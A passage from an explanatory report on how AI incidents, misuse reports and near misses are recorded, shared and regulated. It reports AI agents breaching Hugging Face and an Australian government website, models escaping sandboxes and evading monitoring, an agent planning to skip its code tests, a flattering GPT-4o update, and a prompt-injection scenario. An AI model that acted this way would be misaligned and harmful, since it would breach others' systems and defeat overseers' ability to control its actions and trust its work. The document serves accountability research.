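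Beaumont and Anthropic agree that the tools were familiar, and Anthropic itself wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source software. They disagree about how much Claude contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but observed that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had really accelerated. This also matters to the database's editors, who must judge whether an AI system was implicated and, with only the published evidence, have to take Anthropic's word for it.

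There is little reason to think Anthropic made the story up. In the report, the company did promote its products, advising security teams to use AI and presenting Claude as crucial for defense. But it also disclosed that hackers had deceived Claude into helping them and had broken into several organisations before Anthropic stopped them, and a company inventing a story to advertise itself would probably have chosen a more flattering one.

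Later events have made the account more plausible but have not confirmed it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the method the company described in 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the framework that GTG-1002 had to build.

The 2026 report is also easier to check. It has sections for indicators of compromise, and some of its findings match those of other investigators. For example, it describes a Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had documented in July 2026. Microsoft's work supports only Anthropic's account of the Russian case, and no comparable outside confirmation of the GTG-1002 campaign seems to have become public.

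### ChatGPT influence campaigns and Gemini phishing sites

Other developers' reports reach the databases in a similar way. On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users had produced social media posts and cartoons about American data centers, electricity costs and tariffs. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), a case study of one cluster, describes people who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), the campaigns do not appear to have been effective.

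The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1580* has three attached reports, and its description begins "OpenAI reported that". The first report is OpenAI's announcement, which is the original source. The database labels it a "post-incident response" and tags the page "Responded", which suggests that OpenAI was answering somebody else's accusation. A reader could wrongly assume that two parties had given their accounts. The record also lists OpenAI as both the developer of the system and one of the parties harmed.

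The other two reports are an article in *The New York Times* and an analysis by Alethea, a company that studies online manipulation. Both cover wider foreign efforts to inflame the American debate about data centers. They make it more believable that Chinese operators would want to join in, but they can't confirm who was behind the accounts that OpenAI banned.

Better support came in August. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) records that X, the social media platform, had uncovered a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts. About 200 of them were spreading AI-generated material about data centers and energy, including text from ChatGPT. X's finding comes from different evidence than OpenAI's, because X can examine accounts and posts, while OpenAI can examine the prompts that produced the text. The OECD's summary does not establish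 that the two companies found the same people.

On June 12, 2026, Google sued Outsider Enterprise, a cybercrime network based in China, for allegedly using Gemini, Google's AI model, to help create phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal people's details. Google alleged that the network had sent 2.5 million text messages to Android users during two weeks in May. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1534* (2026) has three reports, all versions of one *New York Times* story. Two come from the newspaper's Chinese edition, and the database machine-translated them back into English.

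eWeek's *The Scam Texts Flooding Your Phone Were Built With Google's Own AI* cites an FBI estimate that the network had stolen 3.87 million credit card numbers and caused about $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023. This supports Google's claim that the network defrauded people on a large scale, but it does not show how much of the fraud depended on Gemini, for which the public has only Google's account. OECD's *Google Sues Chinese Cybercrime Group for Using Gemini AI in Large-Scale Scams* (2026) nevertheless calls AI's involvement "explicit". A court could examine Google's evidence, although defendants in China may never appear to contest it.

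These records are also a bad basis for counting misuse. Anthropic's August 2025 report covered extortion, North Korean schemes to get IT jobs and the sale of ransomware, but the AI Incident Database's *Claude Code* page lists all three under one ID, Incident 1201. If Anthropic had reported them separately, the database might well have listed them as separate incidents. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic called the cases in its September 2026 report its "most notable and novel" and warned that they were not typical misuse.

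### A threat report that allegedly caused harm

Indicators of compromise would have helped outsiders test Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, but publishing them can hurt bystanders. On December 30, 2025, the threat-intelligence firm Koi Security published a report on a Chinese hacking operation. The report listed a domain belonging to MeetingTV, a videoconferencing startup, as part of the hackers' infrastructure. Security vendors and network providers then allegedly began blocking MeetingTV's services. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026) covers the case because MeetingTV blames Koi's AI-assisted analysis platform.

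Koi removed the domain on February 12, 2026, and stated that it had no evidence of any connection to the hackers. Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings* (2026) reports that vendors continued to block the domain. Michael Robertson, MeetingTV's chief executive, asked numerous vendors to lift the blocks, but most either did not reply or indicated that their corporate customers would expect the blocking to continue. By early June, some had started to downgrade the domain from "malicious" to "medium-risk".

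Koi's correction shows that it had published a domain it could not connect to the attackers. It is much less clear whether AI caused the mistake. MeetingTV, which sued in March, argues that a browser extension central to Koi's reasoning is missing from Koi's own list of extensions, and that an AI system may have invented the link. Axios found no direct evidence for the AI claim in the court filings, and a human analyst could have made the same error.

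The cause of the blocking is also in dispute. Koi argues that vendors may have acted on earlier complaints about MeetingTV or on research by another security firm, Proofpoint. Koi also says that it never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker and that the law protects security research as speech. CTech reported in early July that Palo Alto Networks, which bought Koi in April, had asked the court to dismiss the case.

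Anthropic's investigation carried a similar risk. Its staff used Claude "extensively" to analyze the data on GTG-1002, although Claude had been inventing results for the attackers. The report does not describe how they checked Claude's analysis. Anthropic published no domains or addresses, so a mistake could hardly have caused readers of the report to block an innocent firm. But a mistake in the indicators it shared privately could have caused the recipients to block one, and that firm would have had more trouble than MeetingTV finding out why.

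### Whether developers submit their own reports

Anyone, including AI developers, can submit documents to the AI Incident Database, but there is no public evidence that any developer regularly submits verified misuse reports or has promised to. In the documented route, the company publishes its findings, journalists usually write about them, and a contributor or editor then enters the documents in the database. Often only the company has verified the central claims.

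*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed that a neutral organisation collect private incident information from companies under non-disclosure agreements and anonymise it. At the time, volunteers and contractors were filling the database from public sources. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) described the database as also drawing on "reporting from developers", but more recent descriptions do not. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) lists journalists, users and researchers as the people who submit incidents. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which audited incident reporting forms, describes the contents as reports that have appeared in the news media.

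The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at how developers disclose incidents. Its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists eight public misuse reports by OpenAI since February 2024, two by Anthropic in 2025 and one by Google. It also mentions an agreement among developers to share information privately, but lists no submissions to incident databases.

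MIT's repository lists risks rather than events, so a misuse report would be unlikely to appear there. A related MIT project, the *AI Incident Tracker*, classifies records from the AI Incident Database, so a report can reach MIT's researchers after the database's editors have added it.

A developer's employee could have submitted a report anonymously. The "post-incident response" label on OpenAI's announcement does not show who submitted it, because the label identifies only the document's author.

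McGregor blames the lack of sharing largely on the risk of product-liability suits. He cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending. Misuse is a partial exception. Developers publish those reports voluntarily, perhaps because an outsider is the obvious culprit. Submitting an already public report to a database would reveal nothing new, but it would add to the number of incidents listed under the company's name.

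### What a useful misuse report would contain

An editor needs to know when the misuse happened, which model was involved, what harm followed and who confirmed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also recommends stating whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred or was only plausible. A good report would separate what the developer saw in its logs from what it inferred and what the attackers claimed. Anthropic does this in places in its 2026 report, writing, for instance, that criminals who had broken into an energy company "claimed" they could control the chargers in customers' homes.

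Readers also need some idea of what AI changed. Anthropic now tries to assess this as "uplift", meaning how much faster, more widely or more deeply an attacker could operate with AI than without it. A developer would also have to report how many cases it found and how it chose which to publish, so that readers could judge how representative the published cases are. Developers should date their corrections so that a database editor can tell whether Anthropic, for example, still claims "thousands of requests per second".

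Some details are dangerous to publish. Easterly wanted to see prompts and code samples, which would help defenders understand the attack but could also help other attackers repeat it. Detailed evidence of a group's identity can show the group how investigators recognised it, and the group may then change its habits. Conversations may contain personal information about innocent people, and victims may not want the breach made public. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that reporting forms allow plenty of detail but require as little as possible, so that companies can report without fear of leaking sensitive information.

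Anthropic could have filled other gaps more easily. It could have stated how many of the organisations GTG-1002 targeted had confirmed an intrusion, without naming them. It could also have let an outside investigator inspect the logs and publish a conclusion, which would have given Incident 1263 a second source.

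## Confidential sharing and mandatory reporting

AI companies also report incidents privately to one another, to a trusted intermediary or to a government, and little of this information reaches the public databases. A break-in in the summer of 2026, Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database, tested these channels. OpenAI's models compromised the systems of the model host Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says the evaluation had insufficient safeguards. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach depended on the jurisdiction.

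### MITRE's protected database

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalog, runs a confidential scheme called AI Incident Sharing, which lets a company warn others about an attack on its AI systems without publicly admitting that the attack happened. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) dates the launch of the scheme's website to September 2024, but Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* dates it to April 2025.

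ShadowRay is an example of the attacks MITRE has in mind. For seven months, unknown attackers exploited a weakness in Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many computers. They stole sensitive data and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. MITRE published a case study of ShadowRay in ATLAS, its public catalog of attacks on AI systems. A company that suffers a similar attack may not want to be named in a public case study.

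Anyone can submit an incident to MITRE through a public form. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), Christina Liaghati of MITRE says the form has few required fields to make reporting easier. According to slides by Liaghati and Baker (2024), companies then share incidents under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE stores them in a protected database. MITRE can anonymise an incident and pass it to a "trusted community". It considers each submitter's organisation for membership of that community, so a company that wants to learn from others' incidents has a reason to report its own.

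MITRE's partners in the project include Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the security company CrowdStrike and FS-ISAC, a centre through which banks and other financial firms warn one another about threats.

MITRE's scheme is mainly for attacks on AI systems, so it is a poor fit for many of the events in public databases. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation on planned US government guidance, separates such attacks from harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI systems. No AI system was attacked when the woman in Florida lost $15,000 to an apparently cloned voice, and in the Hugging Face breach, AI carried out the attack.

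MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents it has received. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new attack techniques and 20 new case studies in the public catalog but give no figure for confidential submissions. In their slides, Liaghati and Baker count more than 150 organisations using ATLAS, not submissions, and were still asking for volunteers to test the submission system. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the protected database holds many incidents or almost none.

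### Exchanges between AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the agreement covers. Members can share weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards), and threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them. They can also share evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons.

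The agreement would cover only part of a case like the Claude espionage campaign. Anthropic could share the prompts the hackers used to deceive Claude and what it learned about Claude's hacking ability. The list of organisations they targeted does not clearly fit any of the agreement's categories. The agreement would probably not cover a voice-clone scam at all if the product used had no safeguards to bypass.

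Members may use what they receive only for purposes related to safety and security, such as improving safeguards and testing models. Public disclosure is not one of the nine permitted uses. The Forum credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements". Its *Progress Update* mentions collections of jailbreaks among the material members exchanged. The 2026 brief does not count the items or describe any of the improvements, so the claim is hard to assess.

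In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance announced plans for its own exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, to cover threats that involve AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

### What the law requires companies to report

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government. California enacted its own law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December.

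The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applications. Both cover "serious incidents", which directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition resembles the OECD's, but the word "serious" excludes many smaller harms.

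| | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National regulators | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
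| What counts | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Broadly the same as in California |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| What the public sees | No routine publication | No routine publication | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | An annual report from the office |
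| Status in December 2026 | In force | Mostly without practical effect | In force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, replaces Article 55's vague deadline with specific ones. Developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They can send an incomplete first report and add to it later.

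Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027, so the article probably covers few if any systems yet.

When a deadline starts matters as much as its length. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that spends two months deciding could still report on time.

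### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, each with a high threshold. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

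The Hugging Face breach was an intrusion into another company's systems with no known injuries, and California officials concluded that it did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company now wanted a stronger version.

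OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident. They also do not require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The public learned of this and similar breaches from AI companies, the companies their agents had attacked, independent researchers and government evaluators.

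Developers also may have no logs from downloaded models, so a legal duty to report what they discover would achieve little in those cases. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm that used publicly available AI models running on local machines and adapted its strategy as it spread from device to device. Matias and Zhang cite the worm in arguing for independent incident reporting that extends beyond frontier models.

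### Tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 26, 2026, Axios reported that AI companies knew of far more incidents than the public did. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which the companies' models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Neither company has published this total. These cases concern the models' own actions, not the customer misuse that developers describe in their published reports.

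The models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from sandboxes (closed environments for testing software), hijacked websites and tried to evade monitoring. The total combines successful attempts with failures, and real-world events with internal tests. In some tests, staff deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Most cases were "not known to have caused real-world harm".

The AI Incident Database had issued about 1,800 incident IDs by mid-November, less than a tenth of even 20,000. The two totals count different things, so the gap doesn't show that the database missed more than 90% of AI incidents. The database would usually class an attempt that a sandbox contained as an issue rather than an incident, or exclude it. It also groups related events. Mills describes hundreds of agents coordinating the attack on Hugging Face through a message board, which fits under one ID. A company that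 counted each agent's run separately would have hundreds of entries for the same attack.

The volume of testing could explain much of the total. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a task it could complete only by escaping a sandbox, and disclosed that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 similar runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, although most are presumably less likely to provoke an escape attempt.

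These explanations do not rule out harm. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, asks about the cases not covered by the statement that "most" were not known to have caused harm. If 1% of 20,000 cases had caused harm, that would be 200 cases, more than the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July. Nobody outside the investigations knows the true share. The cases not known to have caused harm may also have caused some that has not been found, especially while the companies are still investigating.

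Some cases had certainly affected people and organisations outside the AI companies. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Anthropic commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour.

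The gap between private and public records is good evidence that developers hold information others would need to judge how well they control their models, but weak evidence that they concealed serious harm. In some cases the developers had not noticed the incidents. According to Matias and Zhang, companies looked for similar incidents after the Hugging Face breach and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A legal duty to report does little to reveal incidents a company has not found, unless the law also requires the company to look for them.

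### Should near misses be mandatory?

The Frontier Model Forum and GovAI disagree about whether companies should have to report events that fall below the current legal thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other early warnings. It argues that a broad legal duty to report would overwhelm regulators and make companies less willing to share information with one another. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and use inside the company.

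The Axios figures support the Forum's concern about volume. If 20,000 cases had accumulated over six months, a regulator that required a report on each would have received about 110 a day, many about agents that failed to escape a test environment. But the Hugging Face breach is a strong argument against leaving everything below the threshold to voluntary channels, because Altman called it the most severe incident OpenAI had seen and California had no right to a report on it.

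A narrower reporting duty would avoid most of the conflict. Developers could file a separate report for each event in which a model reached someone else's systems without permission, and report all other events as periodic totals by type. They would also need to report the number of runs that produced those totals (the exposure E in N = E × h × s) so that a regulator could calculate a rate.

### Learning from incidents and punishing them

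Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions: its policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is voluntary, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report.

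A reporting system's policy goal influences most of its other design choices. A system for learning depends on candid reports from people who may have made the mistake themselves, while a system for accountability needs names and penalties. Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals, because people are less likely to volunteer a report to a regulator that might fine them for it. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

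US aviation separates confidential reporting from enforcement. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to penalise them and removes identifying details before publishing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents, which go to investigators through other channels.

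In NASA's confidential system, the recipient knows who submitted a report but protects that person's identity. MITRE's scheme is similar. A fully anonymous system protects reporters more, but nobody can ask them for missing details. SB 53 is closer to the accountability model, since a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The Forum worries about mixing confidential sharing with mandatory reporting and recommends that sharing information with other companies should not by itself create a duty to report to a regulator.

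The Federal Aviation Administration also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs, with separate ones for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the agency's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Using that figure as the share s in the formula, 1,000 recorded collisions would imply about 1,100 real ones. No AI incident database has a comparable estimate. The leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come mostly from civil society, whereas eight of the nine fields have reporting regimes that go beyond independent databases.

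SB 53 widens coverage slightly by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. But an outsider would seldom have the evidence to establish that one occurred, because the definition depends on matters such as whether a model deceived its developer.

### What an investigator would need to see

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose an agent visits a web page containing hidden instructions and then emails its user's private files to a stranger. The developer's failure to filter the agent's inputs is a system factor, and the malicious page is a contextual factor. The agent made a cognitive error if it mistook the page's text for a request from its user. The developer can improve the filter or the model's training, and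 the user can block the page.

To find out which causes mattered, an investigator would need logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs should include the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But the chain of thought may not reveal a model's intentions, because a developer that penalises such reasoning during training can teach the model to hide them.

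Public databases usually lack this material because it can contain private data or trade secrets. In Incident 1828, for example, Epoch AI could not read the agents' reasoning or identify the models. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. It also recommends requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, which could have identified the models in this incident.

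Sometimes even the developer is unsure what caused an incident. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. A company with a 15-day deadline can often report what happened but may still not know why. The EU code's system of a quick first report followed by updates suits this kind of incident better than a single deadline.

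### What to publish and what to withhold

Secrecy is most justified when the details would help an attacker. A collection of working jailbreaks, for example, would be as useful to a scammer as to the members of the Frontier Model Forum.

Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason to withhold a record, because an injured person may need that record to prove their case, but the fear still affects what companies write down and share. GovAI proposes experimenting with safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports, together with independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Aviation's waiver suggests that such protection can work if it is narrow, and a company should not be able to escape responsibility for harming somebody just by reporting the harm first.

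Neither concern justifies hiding the whole incident indefinitely. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, a regulator could usually publish a notice giving the date, the developer, the kind of harm and which facts it had confirmed, without helping attackers much. A database editor could then attach the notice to an existing incident ID and remove "reportedly" from the facts the regulator had confirmed.

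California's annual summaries will not allow this, because they will be anonymised and will combine incidents. Readers may be unable to tell whether an incident in the summary is already in a public database. Officials may also have to keep the descriptions vague, because so few companies train frontier models that details could reveal which one was responsible. The Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, so the first summary could omit it, even though OpenAI's chief executive considered it the company's most severe incident.

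## The OECD monitor and its records of hazards

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news every day and select which stories to record as incidents or hazards. It doesn't rely on reports from companies, as regulators do, or on people submitting documents, as the AI Incident Database does.

### From news article to record

The monitor's articles come from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". The monitor takes the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. According to the OECD's published method, there are about 1,000 such events a day.

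OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then filters out events that look irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated, based on Event Registry's summaries. The models repeat both steps on the text of each article, and the event gets the most common label. If GPT-4o labels an event as an incident but two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.

A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles in different outlets, chosen by the outlets' national rankings. The software then finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries and uses o3-mini to check whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, it creates a new record.

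The published steps include no human review. The model writes the summary when the record first appears, so a correction in the press two weeks later would not normally change the summary.

The OECD adopted this method in November 2024. The previous method, described in OECD's *Event Registry data*, included a program that scored how negative an article's first five sentences were. The OECD is relabelling the older records, but until it finishes, graphs that span November 2024 will partly reflect the change of method.

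### One incident and one hazard

Every record in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* includes a machine-written explanation of its label, such as incident or hazard. Under November 10, 2026, the monitor lists the case of Christopher Woolcott, who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration. He hoped to move the company's share price, and a British court gave him a suspended prison sentence. According to the explanation, the case is an incident because ChatGPT was central to the deception, which "directly led to financial harm and legal consequences".

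The conviction makes the fraud better established than most events in the monitor, but the harm is less clear. A breach of financial rules is not on the OECD's list of harms, so the label is correct only if somebody lost money. The explanation describes the damage to investors only as "potential".

A hazard from the same day concerns a Bulgarian bill that would let software flag disability decisions for review. The country's ombudsman, Velislava Delcheva, warned that people could wrongly lose their payments. According to the monitor's explanation, this is a hazard because such losses would violate people's rights but the article reported no actual case. Its claim that the software would involve AI is an inference from the article's description of automated risk detection.

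That explanation rules out two categories that the published method doesn't mention, "Complementary Information" (updates on past incidents or responses to them) and "Beneficial Use". The OECD has evidently changed its instructions to the models without updating its description of the method.

### How many records there are

Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 records in spring 2026, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312, more than a third, were hazards. The monitor had about 18,935 records by November 10 and about 19,660 by December 5, an increase of 29 a day. That is close to the average of 30 that the OECD gives in one part of its method page, though another part gives ten. At 30 a day, the models discard about 97% of the AI events they examine.

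The OECD does not present the rising total as a sign that AI is becoming more dangerous. On the monitor's front page, it notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a conference presentation by the monitor's builders, describes the share as stable. Dividing by the amount of AI news removes some of the effect of growing media interest, but it doesn't give a harm rate, because the number of articles about chatbots is a poor guide to how often people use them. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) examines only press coverage, sorting the records into 14 themes and tracking which ones receive proportionally more or less of it.

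### What "could plausibly lead to" excludes

The hazard label is most useful for a specific situation that could go wrong. In September 2026, for example, the OECD recorded a newly found fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's autopilot software that could leave pilots without automated help during an aborted landing. Boeing had delivered more than 2,000 of the planes, and nobody had been hurt. An outsider could check that the fault exists, count the aircraft and see that the danger ends when airlines install the corrected software.

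Many hazard records are less definite, and some report only that somebody made a statement about AI. In early December the monitor listed a speech about catastrophic risks from AI by Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6. It also listed a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction. In November it listed a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Perset and Aranda's notes on the definition allow such records because they count "AI-related risks" as hazards whenever those risks could lead to incidents. The monitor can therefore list a general risk when a prominent person mentions it to a reporter.

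Some warnings are about harm that has supposedly already happened. In a November record, the police commissioner of Hyderabad warned banks about hackers using AI agents. The summary mentions "significant financial fraud" as a result, but according to the explanation, the record is labelled a hazard because no harm had occurred. Either the record should be labelled an incident or the summary is wrong.

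The hazard label fits simulation results better, since an experiment did take place. The OECD recorded a study in which the startup Emergence let AI agents interact in virtual societies. The agents developed their own shorthand, and people could not understand up to half of their messages. According to the record's explanation, humans could lose effective oversight of such agents. This is plausible, but the explanation leaves out the steps from unreadable messages to an injury or a loss. The AI Incident Database would normally class a result like this as an issue.

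A simulated military strike in July is harder to justify as a hazard. In the simulation, a drone located an enemy radar and passed its position to a French fighter jet. The drone worked as its makers intended, and the OECD's explanation for listing the event relies on what such weapons might do in a real war. By that reasoning, any investment in AI weapons is a hazard, and the OECD did list a $1.8 billion funding round for the German defence company Helsing as one.

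The OECD monitor also records precautions against AI risks as hazards, so a successful campaign for AI safety would probably increase the number of recorded hazards. It recorded a hazard when Google and Mozilla began phasing out an encryption standard after a US government warning about AI, when a US congressman proposed a treaty to ban self-improving AI, and when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to slow development.

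In practice, the phrase "could plausibly lead to" excludes most AI news, because in most stories nobody raises a danger. Harms that are improbable, decades away or in dispute can still qualify, because the definition sets no minimum probability or deadline. In one September record, an investor predicted that AI could halve the price of Bitcoin, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the rival cryptocurrency Ethereum, disputed the prediction.

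A stricter rule would require each hazard record to identify an existing system, the harm it could cause and what would end the danger. The Boeing fault would meet this rule, but the MI6 speech would not. Policymakers might still want to see such speeches, since an intelligence chief may know about a threat before journalists do, so the OECD could list them separately as warnings.

### Near misses with different labels

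Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, but the models do not always do so. In December, bank staff and police stopped an 81-year-old man in Taiwan from sending money to a romance scammer who had used AI-generated pictures. The models labelled the case an incident, although the harm was "narrowly averted" according to the explanation. They also labelled it an incident when OpenAI's bots tried and failed to get into US government websites in September. But when police in Argentina raided the home of a 15-year-old who had allegedly planned a school attack with ChatGPT, the monitor recorded a hazard because the police had prevented the harm.

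One could argue that the deception itself distressed the man, which would support the Taiwan label, but the explanation does not include that argument. An analyst who needs to separate harm from near harm would have to reread the records, which now also takes slightly more work. In July each entry on the public list had a severity field reading "AI hazard" or "AI incident", but by September the entries no longer displayed it.

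### How one event becomes several records

The software collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of media coverage and warns that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Lawsuits, inquiries and new laws usually come much later.

In June 2026, for instance, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website. One record in the OECD monitor, dated September 27, covers the breach and the Australian Senate's decision to summon the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Another, dated November 10, covers the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator. The November record is labelled an incident because the breach had caused harm, although the accompanying explanation describes the regulator as a response. A graph of incidents by record date would show one in September and another in November for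 a breach that happened in June.

Duplicates also appear within the four days because o3-mini sometimes fails to match stories about the same event. Bitcoin's fall below $50,000 in December, amid fears that AI would break its cryptography, has two records with the same date. The OECD's list for September 12 has two records of the agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. Anthropic's September misuse report has one record dated September 10 and another dated September 11.

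The monitor also makes the opposite mistake of combining separate events in one record. A record from September 4 covers both the Hugging Face break-in and a copyright lawsuit over news articles that OpenAI and Microsoft used for training. The number of records can therefore be higher or lower than the number of events, although errors that add records seem to be more common.

### Chatbots and self-harm: 77 records, three cases

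Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect for one topic. They wanted to know how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The monitor exports only 100 results at a time, so they downloaded several batches. They filtered for American cases that involved chatbots or generated content and resulted in death, injury or psychological harm, then used a language model to pick out the relevant records.

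It found eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and "composite narratives" (general stories that combine many cases or describe a pattern), one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost tenfold |
| Individual cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 | Threefold |
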